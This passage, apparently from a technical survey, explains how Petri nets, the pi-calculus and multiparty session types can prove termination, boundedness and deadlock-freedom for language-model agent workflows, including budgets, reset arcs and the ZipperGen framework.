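Fuel is a finite counter that every repeatable step must decrease and nothing refills. In a Petri net, we can represent it by adding a place. If we add a place `fuel` with five tokens to the original pipeline, *analyse* takes one of them each time it fires, in addition to the token from `a`. The matrix gains a row with −1 under *analyse* and zeros elsewhere.

The following weights pass the termination test:

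| Place | `start` | `a` | `v` | `done` | `fuel` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

*Research* removes a token of weight 1 and adds one of weight 0. *Analyse* adds weight 1 in `v` and removes weight 2 from `fuel`. *Send-back* and *accept* each remove weight 1. Each of the four transitions therefore lowers the total weight by exactly 1. The start marking weighs 1 + 2 × 5 = 11, so no run has more than eleven firings. Fuel tokens have weight 2 because each one allows one analysis and the verdict that follows it.

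A run with one *research*, five *analyse* and five *send-back* firings reaches the bound, so no smaller bound would be correct. With four fuel tokens the bound is 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, the same as for the earlier version with three send-backs and a final rejection. The weights do not depend on the start marking, so they also give bounds for start markings that nobody modelled separately. If three research tasks share a pool of five fuel tokens, the start marking weighs 3 + 10 = 13, so the three tasks together take at most 13 firings.

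The proof requires that `fuel` have no incoming arc, and repair breaks this condition. Bhardwaj and colleagues model repair with a reset arc, which plain nets do not have. *Forward Analysis for WSTS, Part III (2017)* lists reset nets among those for which the Karp–Miller construction may never finish.

It also matters which transition uses the fuel. If *send-back* consumed it instead of *analyse*, *accept* would be the only move left for a draft in `v` once the fuel ran out. The verifying agent in the net could then only approve the last draft, whereas a real agent can also reject it. The net would need an extra transition for this final rejection before any proof about it applied to the workflow.

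### Giving up when the fuel runs out

The eleven-firing run stops with a token in `a` and none in `fuel`. A task is still waiting, but no transition can fire and the run has not produced a report. So although the net always terminates, it does not always complete.

One repair is to add a fifth transition, *give up*, which turns a token in `a` into a token in `done`. It represents delivering the latest draft marked "unverified". The previous weights no longer work because *give up* would leave the total unchanged. Raising `start` to 2, `a` to 1 and `v` to 2 fixes this. The new bound is 2 + 2 × 5 = 12, which a run reaches if it uses all the fuel and then fires *give up*.

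Every run now ends with a token in `done`. The places `start`, `a`, `v` and `done` together always hold exactly one token. A token in `start` enables *research*, one in `a` enables *give up*, and one in `v` enables *accept*, so the net can only stop when the token is in `done`. Some fuel may be left over. Leftover fuel does not count as pending work, but it violates the strict definition of workflow soundness, which requires every place except the exit to be empty.

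The program gives up only when the fuel is gone. The net allows this whenever a token is in `a`, even straight after the research, because a transition in a plain net cannot require a place to be empty. The net therefore over-approximates the program by including runs in which the workflow gives up while it still has attempts left.

The bound of twelve still holds despite these extra runs. But the net completes only because *give up* is always available, so the real workflow delivers something on every run only if its code delivers the draft when the fuel runs out. If the developer forgot that branch, checking the net would not reveal the mistake.

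Because the fuel has a known maximum, a slightly larger net can avoid the approximation. It has an extra place, `spent`, which starts empty and gains a token each time *analyse* fires. The places `fuel` and `spent` then hold five tokens between them until the workflow gives up. If *give up* takes five tokens from `spent`, it can fire only after the fifth analysis, when `fuel` is empty. This builds the number five into the net, so changing the budget requires changing an arc, whereas the approximate version works for any amount of fuel.

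### How hard the questions are in general

Complexity theory measures how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input, here the net. The results depend heavily on whether the start marking is fixed.

| Question about a plain Petri net | One given start marking | Every start marking |
|---|---|---|
| Is it bounded? | EXPSPACE-complete | Polynomial time |
| Does it terminate? | EXPSPACE-complete | Polynomial time |
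| Can it reach a given marking? | Ackermann-complete | – |

EXPSPACE-complete means that an algorithm can solve the problem with exponentially growing memory, and that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For boundedness, Esparza and Nielsen credit the upper bound to Charles Rackoff and the lower bound to Richard Lipton. Rackoff showed that an unbounded net always has a token-generating sequence of at most doubly exponential length. A search can guess such a sequence step by step, keeping only a few markings and a step counter in memory, so exponential space is enough. Karp and Miller's tree can take far more space, because its size can outgrow every primitive recursive function, a class that includes all towers of exponentials.

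*Efficient Algorithms for Asymptotic Bounds on Termination Time in VASS* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2018) gives the same complexity for termination from a fixed start. It studies vector addition systems with states (VASS), which are equivalent to Petri nets for this purpose. The polynomial-time results in the right-hand column come from linear programming, as in the tests above. *Structural Liveness of Conservative Petri Nets* (2025) calls boundedness from every start "substantially easier than boundedness" from a given one. It is unusual for the stronger claim to be easier to check, and this is a good reason to try the linear tests first.

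Reachability is much harder. It matters for proper completion because a run is meant to end in one exact marking. Ernst Mayr proved in 1981 that the problem is decidable, but its complexity stayed open for decades. Jérôme Leroux and Sylvain Schmitz proved an upper bound in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension* (2019). Czerwiński and Orlikowski proved the matching lower bound in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (2021), as Leroux did independently.

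The Ackermann function comes from a sequence of increasingly fast-growing functions. The first doubles its input, and each later function applies the one before it *n* times, starting from 1. Repeated doubling gives 2ⁿ, and repeating that gives a tower of *n* twos. A tower of four is 65,536, and a tower of five is 2 to the power of 65,536. The Ackermann function applies the *n*th function in the sequence to *n*, so it eventually outgrows them all.

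Reachability has lower known upper bounds for nets with few places. Chen, Fu and Zheng (2026), in *Improving Reachability in Vector Addition Systems through Pumpability*, showed that polynomial memory is enough to decide it for systems with four counters, which correspond to places. For five counters, they gave the first elementary upper bound, meaning one that fits within a tower of exponentials of fixed height.

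### Why small workflow nets are usually easy

The lower bounds come from nets designed to be hard to analyze. For instance, Esparza's proof that exponential memory is needed builds a net of size around *n*² that simulates counters with values up to 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. A research pipeline with a retry limit of five doesn't simulate counters like these.

Most workflow nets are also bounded by design, and a bounded net has finitely many reachable markings, so a program can list them all. The pipeline with five fuel tokens and the simpler *give up* transition has 18 reachable markings: one before research, six with the token in `a`, five with it in `v`, and six with it in `done`. With *F* fuel tokens, the pipeline has 3*F* + 3, so even a limit of a thousand attempts gives only 3,003.

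The shape of the net can also make boundedness and termination easier to decide. In the original pipeline, every transition takes one token and produces one, so the number of tokens never changes. Esparza calls a net of this kind an S-net, and with a single token it has at most as many markings as places. Boundedness can also be easier to decide when everything else in the net connects to a few central places, as when one supervising agent hands work to many others. *Small Vertex Cover makes Petri Net Coverability and Boundedness Easier* (2010) gives an algorithm for boundedness whose memory use grows exponentially with the size of a vertex cover, but only polynomially with the size of the rest of the net. A vertex cover is a set of places that contains at least one of any two places linked by a transition.

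Parallel work is the main exception. Esparza notes that a net with *n* places and at most one token in each can have 2ⁿ markings. He adds that nearly every interesting question about such nets, including whether an infinite run exists, needs polynomial memory and probably exponential time. Ten copies of the 18-marking pipeline running in parallel have 18¹⁰ markings, about 3.6 trillion, which is too many to list in practice. The linear termination test for the same ten copies has 50 weights and 50 inequalities, and proves a bound of 120 firings.

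## Workflow features that make the Petri net questions harder or undecidable

Each transition in a plain Petri net takes a fixed number of tokens from each place and adds a fixed number. Real workflows also cancel all pending work, wait for a queue to empty, act on the contents of a message, and start agents that each need a unique name. A developer usually has to extend the net to model any of these features exactly. For some kinds of extended net, no algorithm can always decide boundedness or termination, so the developer has to approximate or limit the feature.

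### Restoring a spent budget

Suppose a later check rejects the report, and the research pipeline starts again with a full budget of five attempts. The transition for this, *repair*, must leave exactly five tokens in `fuel`, however many were left. A plain transition can add five tokens, but it can't first remove an unknown number, which a reset arc can do. When a transition *t* that resets place *p* fires, it empties *p* before adding its own tokens, so *M*′(*p*) = *W*(*t*, *p*). The reset doesn't affect whether *t* can fire.

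Cancellation needs the same kind of arc. If one of several parallel searches finds the answer, the workflow may cancel the others, however many are still waiting. *Soundness of reset workflow nets* (Blondin, Finkel and colleagues, 2024) gives the cancel and error events of BPMN, a standard notation for business processes, as examples of features that plain workflow nets lack.

Dufourd, Finkel and Schnoebelen (1998), in *Reset nets between decidability and undecidability*, proved that boundedness is undecidable for nets with reset arcs. Reachability is also undecidable for these nets, but termination and coverability are decidable. Coverability is the question of whether a run can reach a marking with at least a given number of tokens in each place. A developer could use it to check whether two agents can ever edit the same file at once. Dufourd, Jancar and Schnoebelen (1999), in *Boundedness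 of reset P/T nets*, proved that boundedness is already undecidable with three reset arcs but remains decidable for nets with two resettable places.

### Why termination survives resets

The reason is that, by Dickson's lemma, markings are well-quasi-ordered when we compare them place by place. This means that every infinite sequence of markings contains one that is followed later by a marking with at least as many tokens in every place.

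Reset nets also satisfy a second condition, compatibility. If a transition leads from *M*₁ to *M*₂, it can also fire from any marking at least as large as *M*₁, and the result is at least as large as *M*₂. This holds because extra tokens never disable a transition, and a place that the transition resets ends up with the same number of tokens from either starting marking. *The Power of Well-Structured Systems* (2014) describes how these two conditions make termination and coverability decidable for a family of models.

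The termination test for plain nets therefore still works for reset nets. A reset net can run for ever exactly when some run reaches a marking at least as large as an earlier marking in the same run. A search through all runs can stop each branch at the first such marking, and the search always finishes because every infinite branch would contain one.

Boundedness needs a stronger condition, because a reset can erase the surplus tokens that would pile up with each repetition in a plain net. Firing *repair* raises `fuel` from zero to five, but firing it again leaves `fuel` at five. The Karp–Miller construction would mark `fuel` with ω, meaning unbounded, even though it never holds more than five tokens. *Nets with tokens which carry data* shows that transfer arcs, which move all the tokens of a place somewhere else, preserve strict growth. Boundedness is therefore decidable for nets with transfers.

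Reachability is undecidable for reset nets because they can simulate a two-counter machine, a program that can increase two counters, decrease them and test them for zero. Any ordinary program can be translated into such a machine. When the machine tests a counter for zero, the net can take the zero branch whatever the counter's value, and doing so resets the counter's place. A third place, `sum`, rises and falls with the counters, but no transition resets it. If the net takes the zero branch when the counter is not zero, `sum` holds more tokens than the two counters together from then on. If the machine empties its counters before halting, the net can therefore reach the halted state with all three places empty only by a run that makes no such mistake, and such a run exists exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm for reachability would therefore solve the halting problem.

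Termination remains decidable for reset nets, but this result is of little practical use. Lazić and colleagues note that the time needed to decide it is not primitive recursive, so it can outgrow any fixed-height tower of exponentials. Bhardwaj and colleagues add that an operator cannot learn from a yes-or-no answer how much work a run will do before it stops, so they prove an explicit bound for a restricted form of repair.

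A budget with a known maximum doesn't need a reset arc. Suppose `fuel` and `spent` always hold five tokens in total. The developer can replace *repair* with six plain transitions, one for each number *j* from 0 to 5. Transition *j* takes *j* tokens from `fuel` and 5 − *j* from `spent`, then puts five into `fuel`. Exactly one of the six has enough tokens at any time. The resulting net is plain and models the reset exactly, but it will still run forever if nothing limits the number of repairs.

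### Waiting for an empty queue

An inhibitor arc, or zero test, lets a transition fire only if a certain place is empty. A workflow needs one to write a summary only when no analyses are pending, or to handle routine requests only when no urgent ones are waiting.

*On Petri Nets with Hierarchical Special Arcs* (Akshay, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2017) explains that two inhibitor arcs are enough to model two-counter machines directly, without guessing. Termination, coverability and reachability therefore become undecidable. The argument from well-quasi-orderings no longer works because an extra token in the tested place disables the transition.

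These questions remain decidable with a single inhibitor arc. They also remain decidable with many such arcs if the places have a fixed order and every transition that requires a place to be empty also requires all the places below it to be empty. Priority queues fit this pattern. A transition that handles routine requests requires the urgent queue to be empty, and one that handles background jobs requires both the urgent and the routine queue to be empty.

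A question that is decidable with each feature alone can become undecidable when features are combined. Coverability is decidable with resets alone and with one inhibitor arc alone, but Akshay and colleagues proved it undecidable with two reset arcs and one inhibitor arc. Termination remains decidable even when a net combines hierarchical zero tests with arbitrary resets. They also showed that with transfers instead of resets, deciding termination is at least as hard as the positivity problem for linear recurrences, which was then a long-standing open problem.

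The simplest remedy is to leave out the test, so that the transition can fire at any time. This over-approximates the workflow, so any bound on the net's steps also holds for the workflow, but the net may have no bound even if the workflow does. Suppose a planner adds ten tasks whenever the queue is empty. Without the test, the planner in the net can fire repeatedly and the queue can grow without limit, although the real queue never holds more than ten tasks.

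A Petri net can test exactly whether a queue is empty if the queue's length is capped. For a cap of ten tasks, the developer adds a place `free` with ten tokens. The planner takes all ten when it creates ten tasks, and each finished task returns one. The planner can fire again only when all ten tokens are back, which means the queue is empty.

### Messages with contents

In a coloured Petri net, tokens carry values called colours, and a transition can require certain values before it fires. In the research pipeline, the token for a draft could carry its topic and the number of times the verifying agent has sent it back.

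If the values come from a finite list, colours are shorthand for a larger plain net. The developer can replace each place with one plain place per colour, and each transition with one copy per permitted combination of colours. With three topics and zero to three send-backs, `v` becomes twelve places. Any question that is decidable for plain nets stays decidable, but the net grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no fields turn one place into 1,024. *CPN-Py* (2025), a Python tool for coloured nets, supports enumerated colour sets and their products. Its file format is also meant for language models that draft or revise nets.

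Letting tokens carry values from an unlimited range can make every question undecidable. A single token that carries two whole numbers acts as a two-counter machine if transitions can add to them, subtract from them and test them for zero. Lazić and colleagues study nets whose tokens carry values from an infinite ordered set, and whose transitions can compare these values but not calculate with them. Termination and coverability are decidable for all such nets, even with resets and transfers, and boundedness is decidable if there are no resets. Such nets can match each reply to its request, because this only requires checking whether two identifiers are equal. But even with equality checks alone, the worst-case time needed to answer each of the three questions grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

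Most of the data in an agent workflow is text, and a proof can usually ignore it by treating the language model's replies as arbitrary choices. The net needs only the fields the code branches on. In *Soundness of Workflow Nets*, van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues make a similar argument for business processes, where a decision may depend on external data or human judgment and the modeller has to treat the decision as a free choice. Counters are the exception, because if the developer drops the number of send-backs from the token, the net loses the limit of three and the loop looks endless.

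### Agents with their own names

An ordinary Petri net can model a supervising agent that starts any number of interchangeable workers, because each start just adds a token. If a reply has to reach one particular worker, each new worker needs a fresh identifier, a value that no other token carries. The nets of Lazić and colleagues can express fresh identifiers, so termination and coverability remain decidable, as does boundedness if there are no resets. The worst-case time to decide coverability for such nets grows faster than the Ackermann function.

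Sub-agents don't need names if each one works alone and reports only to the agent that started it. Recursive Petri nets model this. A transition can start a child with its own marking, and when the child ends, all its descendants end too. Termination, boundedness and even reachability are decidable for these nets.

A cap on the number of agents that exist at once makes the set of names finite. With at most ten workers at a time, ten names are enough, as long as the program reuses a name only when no messages carrying it remain. The developer can then expand the net into a plain Petri net. This cap limits pending work but not the length of the run, because a supervisor could keep replacing finished workers forever. A termination proof also needs a limit on the total number of workers the supervisor starts.

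| Workflow feature | Net extension | Termination | Boundedness | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a budget or cancelling all pending work | Reset arcs | Decidable | Undecidable with three reset arcs | One plain transition for each possible count |
| Acting only when a queue is empty | Inhibitor arcs | Undecidable, unless there is one arc or a hierarchy | Undecidable, unless there is one arc or a hierarchy | Leave out the test or cap the queue |
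| Messages with values from a finite list | Finite colours | Decidable | Decidable | Expand into a plain net |
| Messages with unlimited values, compared only | Data nets | Decidable | Decidable without resets | Keep only the fields on which the code branches |
| Messages with unlimited values and arithmetic | General coloured nets | Undecidable | Undecidable | Use finite colours or treat the result as a free choice |
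| New agents with names of their own | Fresh identifiers | Decidable | Decidable without resets | Cap the number of agents |

### Workflow soundness

Van der Aalst and colleagues define soundness for workflow nets. Such a net has one start place with no incoming arcs and one exit place with no outgoing arcs, and every other node lies on a path between them. No transition may reset the exit. A workflow net is sound if it meets three conditions when it starts with a single token in the start place:

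1. From every reachable marking, the net can still reach the marking with one token in the exit and none elsewhere.
2. Whenever the exit holds a token, every other place is empty.
3. Every transition can fire in some run.

The second condition follows from the first. None of the three conditions rules out an endless loop like the one in the original research pipeline, and van der Aalst and colleagues deliberately accept such loops. They assume fairness, which here means every transition fires infinitely often in any infinite run, so the accepting transition must fire eventually. They consider this reasonable because applications and people make the choices, and because without it every workflow with a loop would count as unsound. Fairness cannot be assumed in a proof that allows the language model to answer anything.

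Soundness is still worth checking. Van der Aalst and colleagues cite a study of more than 2,000 business process models in which at least 10% had errors such as deadlocks. In SAP's reference collection of 604 models, the figure was 20.9%. Some of those models did not distinguish a vacant position from the applications for it, and got stuck when several people applied. A workflow that starts one analysis per question but expects a single answer could fail the same way.

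Agentproof's exit and dead-end checks, which Xavier and colleagues describe as "closely analogous" to soundness, search a graph of steps without counting Petri net tokens. They can therefore miss work that a parallel branch leaves behind.

Soundness is decidable for plain workflow nets. A net is sound exactly when connecting its exit back to its start produces a net that is bounded and live, meaning that every transition can always become enabled again. Checking this takes exponential memory in the worst case, but only polynomial time for free-choice nets, in which any two transitions that share an input place share all their input places. The original pipeline is free-choice, but the version with fuel and *give up* is not, because *analyse* and *give up* both take a token from `a` and only *analyse* needs fuel.

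Van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues proved in *Soundness of Workflow Nets with Reset Arcs* that reset arcs make soundness undecidable. Proper completion requires the net to end in one exact marking, and reachability is undecidable for these nets. Several weaker and stronger versions of soundness are also undecidable. The last version left open was generalised soundness, in which any number of cases can start together and all of them can still finish. Blondin and colleagues proved it undecidable too.

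They also give an example in which a single case can always finish but two cases can't. After both have started, one transition resets the places they share, and only one token ever reaches the exit. Two agent runs that share a queue could fail in the same way if one run cancelled its work by clearing the queue. Giving each run's tokens a separate colour would prevent this.

Blondin and colleagues partly get around the undecidability with an algorithm that correctly reports either that a single case can always finish or that the net lacks generalised soundness. When both are true, it may report either one. Its worst-case running time is not primitive recursive, which they acknowledge rules out immediate applications.

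### Agent frameworks built on Petri nets

Several agent frameworks already use Petri nets, mostly to coordinate agents at run time. In TB-CSPN, Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2025) use language models to extract topics from text and a Petri net to coordinate the agents that act on them. The net is coloured because its tokens carry topics, so the results for plain nets apply directly only if the topics and any other values they carry come from a finite list. TB-CSPN's reported 62.5% faster processing is not evidence that a workflow stops or that its queues stay within a limit.

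Leu proposes Agentic-Nets, which classify transitions by what they do: routing, data transformation, web requests, single language-model calls, agent loops or shell commands. This separates the deterministic part of a workflow from the non-deterministic part, in which agent loops are bounded, whichever language model is used. In the abstract, Leu says this separation supports reasoning about boundedness, but doesn't mention a boundedness or termination theorem. Leu evaluates Agentic-Nets with a preliminary analysis and a case study of a pipeline that extracts and validates knowledge.

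The Agentic-Nets platform runs Petri nets in which tokens are JSON documents and arcs select them with a query language, according to its white paper, *The Harness Control System* (2026). These are in effect coloured nets with potentially unlimited data, for which no general decision procedure exists if the queries and transformations include arithmetic. The platform has useful limits, including capacities on places and escalation after three failed rounds of rework. The white paper describes formal results on boundedness and soundness as "reachable" for systems built on nets, but proves none. Its evidence comes from a public test installation, where 17 nets run a software team, and from counts of tests and completed tasks.

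In *Petri Net-Powered Agents*, an article for the software company HASH, Ma (2026) writes that analysis can find infinite loops and insufficient resources before a run. This is true of plain Petri nets. Ma also suggests using coloured nets to record where results came from, but whether analysis can find these problems in a coloured net depends on how its transitions use the data. The article contains no theorem or experiment.

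Some of these systems can also change their own nets. Agents on the Agentic-Nets platform can create places and transitions while the system runs. The platform validates new transitions before deployment, but the checks described in its white paper cover only query syntax, output rules and the form of actions, and none computes a bound. In *LAMAS*, Dellen, Köhler-Bußmeier and colleagues describe a system whose agents can revise the rules of their own organisation. They note that a planner analysing a system that includes itself "raises performance and decidability issues", so their planner simulates a simplified statistical model of the agents instead.

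A proof about the original net does not cover a loop that an agent adds later. The platform would have to treat each change as a new net and check it before deployment. If the changed net can be expanded into a plain net of manageable size, the linear tests are fast enough to run after every change.

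## Modelling the messages between agents

A place in a Petri net records how many messages are waiting, but not the order in which they arrived. This doesn't matter in the research pipeline, because only one agent works at a time. Messages need their own model when agents run concurrently, when queues hold unread messages, or when the workflow creates channels and agents during the run. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the faults that then appear: races, deadlocks, missed handshakes and premature termination. These faults depend on the order in which the agents act, and designers rarely work through every possible order.

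### The pi-calculus

The pi-calculus is a small language for processes that communicate over named channels. Robin Milner, Joachim Parrow and David Walker published it in 1992. The textbook *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) presents it as an extension of an older calculus that lets processes also send each other the names of channels. An agent can therefore tell another agent where to send its reply.

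The calculus has few constructs:

- ā⟨x⟩.P sends *x* on channel *a* and continues as P;
- a(y).P waits for a message on *a*, calls it *y*, and continues as P;
- P | Q runs P and Q in parallel;
- !a(y).P is a replicated receiver, which starts a new copy of P for every message on *a*;
- (νr)P creates a new channel *r* that only P knows.

A step is a communication in which one process sends on a channel, another receives on the same channel, and both continue. For convenience, P ⊕ Q denotes a process that continues as either P or Q. The textbook omits choice because the other constructs can encode it, with some restrictions. For example, if P and Q both wait on a new channel, a single message on that channel starts whichever receives it.

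The research pipeline with unlimited send-backs then looks like this:

s̄⟨q⟩ | !s(x).ā⟨x⟩ | !a(x).v̄⟨x⟩ | !v(x).(ā⟨x⟩ ⊕ d̄⟨x⟩)

The question *q* arrives on channel *s*. The research agent passes its material to the analysis agent on *a*, and the analysis agent passes a draft to the verifying agent on *v*. The verifying agent either returns the draft on *a* or delivers it on *d*. The message is called *x* throughout because the model does not represent how the agents change the text. If the verifying agent always chooses *a*, the communications on *a* and *v* alternate forever.

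### Termination by typing

The pi-calculus can express any computation, so no procedure can decide termination for all of its processes. A type system can still prove that some of them terminate. Deng and Sangiorgi, in *Ensuring termination by typability*, give four such systems, each a refinement of the one before. The basic idea is to assign every channel a whole-number level and let a replicated receiver send only on channels with a lower level than its own. If one replicated receiver contains another, the checker compares the sends inside the inner receiver with the inner receiver's channel instead of the outer one's.

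*Why this ensures termination.* For each level, count the sends in the process that are not inside a replicated receiver. Every communication uses up one send at some level *k*. An ordinary receiver adds nothing, because the count already included the sends in its continuation. A replicated receiver adds the sends in its body, but all of them are below level *k*. If we compare the counts from the highest level down, like the digits of a number, they fall with every communication, and such a list of counts cannot fall forever. Levels remain valid when processes exchange channel names, because a channel's type also fixes the level of any channel it carries. ∎

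The same argument gives a limit on the number of steps. If no replicated receiver sends more than *b* messages, a message at level *k* leads to at most 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵏ communications, including its own. Deng and Sangiorgi give upper bounds for three of their four systems.

Two agents that hand work back and forth fail the test. The analysis agent, !a(x).v̄⟨x⟩, requires *v* to have a lower level than *a*. The verifying agent sends on *a* when it rejects a draft, so *a* must have a lower level than *v*. No levels satisfy both conditions, just as no weights satisfied the termination test for the corresponding Petri net.

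With at most three send-backs, the developer can give each attempt its own pair of channels, *aᵢ* and *vᵢ*, for *i* from 0 to 3. The verifying agent sends a rejected draft from *vᵢ* on to *aᵢ₊₁*, and after the fourth attempt it can only deliver on *d*. These levels pass the test:

| Channel | s | a₀ | v₀ | a₁ | v₁ | a₂ | v₂ | a₃ | v₃ | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

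Each agent sends one message for each message it receives, always at a lower level. The question on *s* therefore causes at most nine communications before the report reaches *d*, matching the earlier bound of nine steps.

Writing out every attempt is clumsy when the limit is a thousand. Deng and Sangiorgi's examples include encodings of primitive recursive functions, which compute the result for *n* from the result for *n* − 1. A draft that carries a count of its remaining send-backs follows the same pattern. In *Termination in a π-calculus with Subtyping*, Cristescu and Hirschkoff (2011) accept more processes by distinguishing the right to send on a channel from the right to receive on it.

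Levels also work when the workflow creates channels as it runs. Suppose a supervising agent receives jobs on *j* and creates a private reply channel for each one:

!j(x).(νr)(w̄⟨x, r⟩ | r(z).d̄⟨z⟩) | !w(x, r).r̄⟨x⟩

Worker agents receive the job and the reply channel together on *w*, so replies to different jobs can't get mixed up. The channels pass the test with level 2 for *j*, 1 for *w*, and 0 for *r* and *d*. Each job takes three communications before its result appears on *d*, so a hundred jobs take 300, no matter how many workers run at once.

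### A process calculus for tool calls

*Formal Semantics for Agentic Tool Protocols* (Schlapbach, 2026) uses the pi-calculus to describe tool calls under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting language models to tools. In this model, a call triggers a check of its parameters against the tool's declared format. If they fit, the tool runs and returns a result; otherwise the call ends with an error. A call therefore takes at most three transitions, provided the tool returns.

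This does not bound a workflow, because nothing in the model limits how many calls the agent makes. Schlapbach covers one agent and one server, proves no termination theorem, and leaves token budgets to future work. The main theorem states that MCP tool calls behave equivalently to those of an older research framework, Schema-Guided Dialogue. The proof, done by hand, has a gap because it matches one step in the older framework with two in MCP, which the paper's definition of equivalence doesn't allow. A weaker equivalence that ignores internal steps would avoid this problem.

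One of Schlapbach's proposed additions to MCP would have each tool declare how to recover from each kind of error, for example by retrying three times if a service is down. An analyser could use the declared number of retries as a loop limit, as long as the calling program enforces it.

### Finite-state machines with unbounded queues

A model can also represent each agent as a finite-state machine and give each pair of agents a queue in each direction. Brand and Zafiropulo study this model for network protocols in *On Communicating Finite-State Machines* (1983). The queues deliver messages in the order sent, never lose any, and have no maximum length. Every physical queue has a limit, but they note that the limit may be too large to be useful and that it differs between installations.

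Their main example has a user and a server. The user sends a request and waits for the server to report that it has finished. An idle server that detects a fault in itself can send an alarm and wait for the user to acknowledge it. If the request and the alarm cross, each side receives a message for which it has no rule. If the missing rules are added but only make each side read the message and keep waiting, both wait forever with empty queues. Two agents can deadlock in the same way if one asks for work while the other asks for help.

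No algorithm can find all such deadlocks. Brand and Zafiropulo report a proof that it is undecidable whether a system of this kind can deadlock, and whether a given message can ever arrive in a given state. It is also undecidable in general whether the queues are bounded. The proof uses the queues as the tape of a Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer. One agent sends the tape's symbols to a second agent, which returns them in the same order. In each round trip, the first agent simulates one step of the machine by changing only the symbols near the machine's current position. The two agents run forever exactly when the Turing machine does, so termination is undecidable too.

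Some restricted cases remain decidable. If there are two agents and only one of their two queues is unbounded, an algorithm can find every deadlock and every message that can arrive. With three agents, a single unbounded queue makes these questions undecidable, because the third agent can relay information around that queue.

If every queue has a fixed maximum length, the system has finitely many states, and a program can search them all. But there may be many of them. A queue that holds up to ten messages of three kinds has 88,573 possible contents. *Exposure to Deadlock for Communicating Processes is Hard to Detect* (1983) shows that finding deadlocks is PSPACE-hard even with bounded queues, so an algorithm that is fast on every input is unlikely to exist.

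A developer can often ignore message order when proving boundedness and termination. Each agent state becomes a place in a Petri net, and so does each kind of message in each queue. An agent in the net may take any waiting message, whereas the real agent must take the oldest. The net therefore over-approximates the system, so the linear tests for Petri nets apply. These tests may fail for a workflow that is safe only because its messages arrive in order.

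### Session types and projection

With session types, the developer describes the whole conversation once and derives from it what each agent must do, rather than searching the possible executions of finished programs. *Formally Verified Liveness with Multiparty Session Types in Rocq* (Yoshida and van Glabbeek, 2026) calls this description a global type. It specifies who sends to whom, which kinds of message the sender may choose from, and how the protocol continues after each.

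The global type for the research pipeline has two parts:

- Start: Research → Analysis: *material*, then Loop.
- Loop: Analysis → Verifying: *draft*, then Verifying → Analysis: either *reject*, then Loop, or *accept*, then end.

Projection turns a global type into one local type for each agent. The sender of a message gets a send, and the recipient gets a receive. Any other agent skips the exchange. In the version that Yoshida and van Glabbeek use, an agent can do this only if its remaining behaviour is the same in every branch, because otherwise it would have to act on a decision it hadn't been told about. The verifying agent's local type is to receive a draft, then either send *reject* and repeat or send *accept* and end. A type checker compares each agent's program with its local type.

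Programs that pass are deadlock-free. *Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types* (2026) defines a deadlock as a state in which no communication is possible although some participant still has one pending. A workflow that loops forever always has another communication available, so it doesn't count as deadlocked.

The guarantee covers one conversation at a time. *Speak Now* (2026), which applies session types to programs that react to incoming messages, warns that two protocols that are each deadlock-free can deadlock when run together. For example, an agent might wait for approval in one conversation before sending data in another, while its partner waits for the data before giving approval.

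### ZipperGen

ZipperGen is a Python framework that uses projection to coordinate language-model agents. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) defines a small language for writing the global workflow, with statements for messages, actions, conditionals and loops. An action may be a language-model call, a tool call or a human decision. The proofs assume nothing about an action's result except its type.

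Every conditional or loop has an owner, the one agent that evaluates the condition. In the research pipeline, the verifying agent owns the loop:

```
act Research : notes = gather(topic)
msg Research(notes) -> Analysis(notes)
act Analysis : draft = write(notes)
msg Analysis(draft) -> Verifier(draft)
act Verifier : ok = check(draft)
while (not ok)@Verifier {
  msg Verifier(draft) -> Analysis(draft)
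  act Analysis : draft = revise(draft)
  msg Analysis(draft) -> Verifier(draft)
  act Verifier : ok = check(draft)
} exit { epsilon }
```

The word `epsilon` means that nothing more happens when the loop ends. To derive an agent's own program, ZipperGen keeps its actions and the messages it sends or receives. For each conditional or loop, ZipperGen also finds the other agents that appear anywhere inside. Whenever the owner makes a decision, it sends each of them a control message with the outcome. The analysis agent's program is therefore, in plain terms:

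```
receive notes from Research
draft = write(notes)
send draft to Verifier
repeat:
  receive decision from Verifier
  if the decision is to stop: end
  receive draft from Verifier
  draft = revise(draft)
  send draft to Verifier
```

The research agent does not appear in the loop, so it receives no control messages and ends after sending its notes. Control messages carry a tag that ordinary messages cannot have, so an agent cannot mistake a draft for a decision.

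In another workflow by Bollig and colleagues, a planner decides whether a human should review its plan. If so, it sends the plan to the reviewer and then, without waiting for a reply, to an executor. The reviewer and executor both report to an orchestrator, which needs the critique before the result. If the orchestrator read whichever message arrived first, it could read a fast executor's result before the critique. To prevent this, the planner sends the orchestrator a control message indicating that a review is under way, and the orchestrator then reads the reviewer's message first.

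With these broadcasts, projection works for every workflow in the language, without the condition that session types impose on uninvolved agents. Each agent's program grows only modestly, at most in proportion to the length of the workflow times the number of agents.

Bollig and colleagues prove that, if control messages are ignored, the complete executions of the derived programs are exactly those the global workflow describes. They also prove deadlock-freedom, which they define as every partial execution being extendable to a complete one. The difficult case is two workflow parts in sequence, because some agents may have started the second part while others are still in the first. They prove in their "Zipper lemma" that the agents can always finish the first part in a way that fits the work already done in the second. The proof is by induction on the workflow's structure, and the proof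 assistant Lean 4 has checked all the results.

ZipperGen can also let a language model write a workflow during a run. It checks the new workflow's syntax and types before projecting it, so the same deadlock-freedom theorem applies. By default, such a workflow may contain only a sequence of approved actions and messages, without conditionals or loops. Any such workflow takes at most as many steps as it has statements, so the bound is known once the workflow is written. This bound no longer holds if the developer permits loops.

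In a small test, six older models wrote workflows that divided an arithmetic problem among three calculators, with ten runs per model. GPT-4.1's workflows all passed the checks on the first attempt, but only six of the ten gave the right answer. Three smaller models never produced a valid workflow in up to eight attempts per run.

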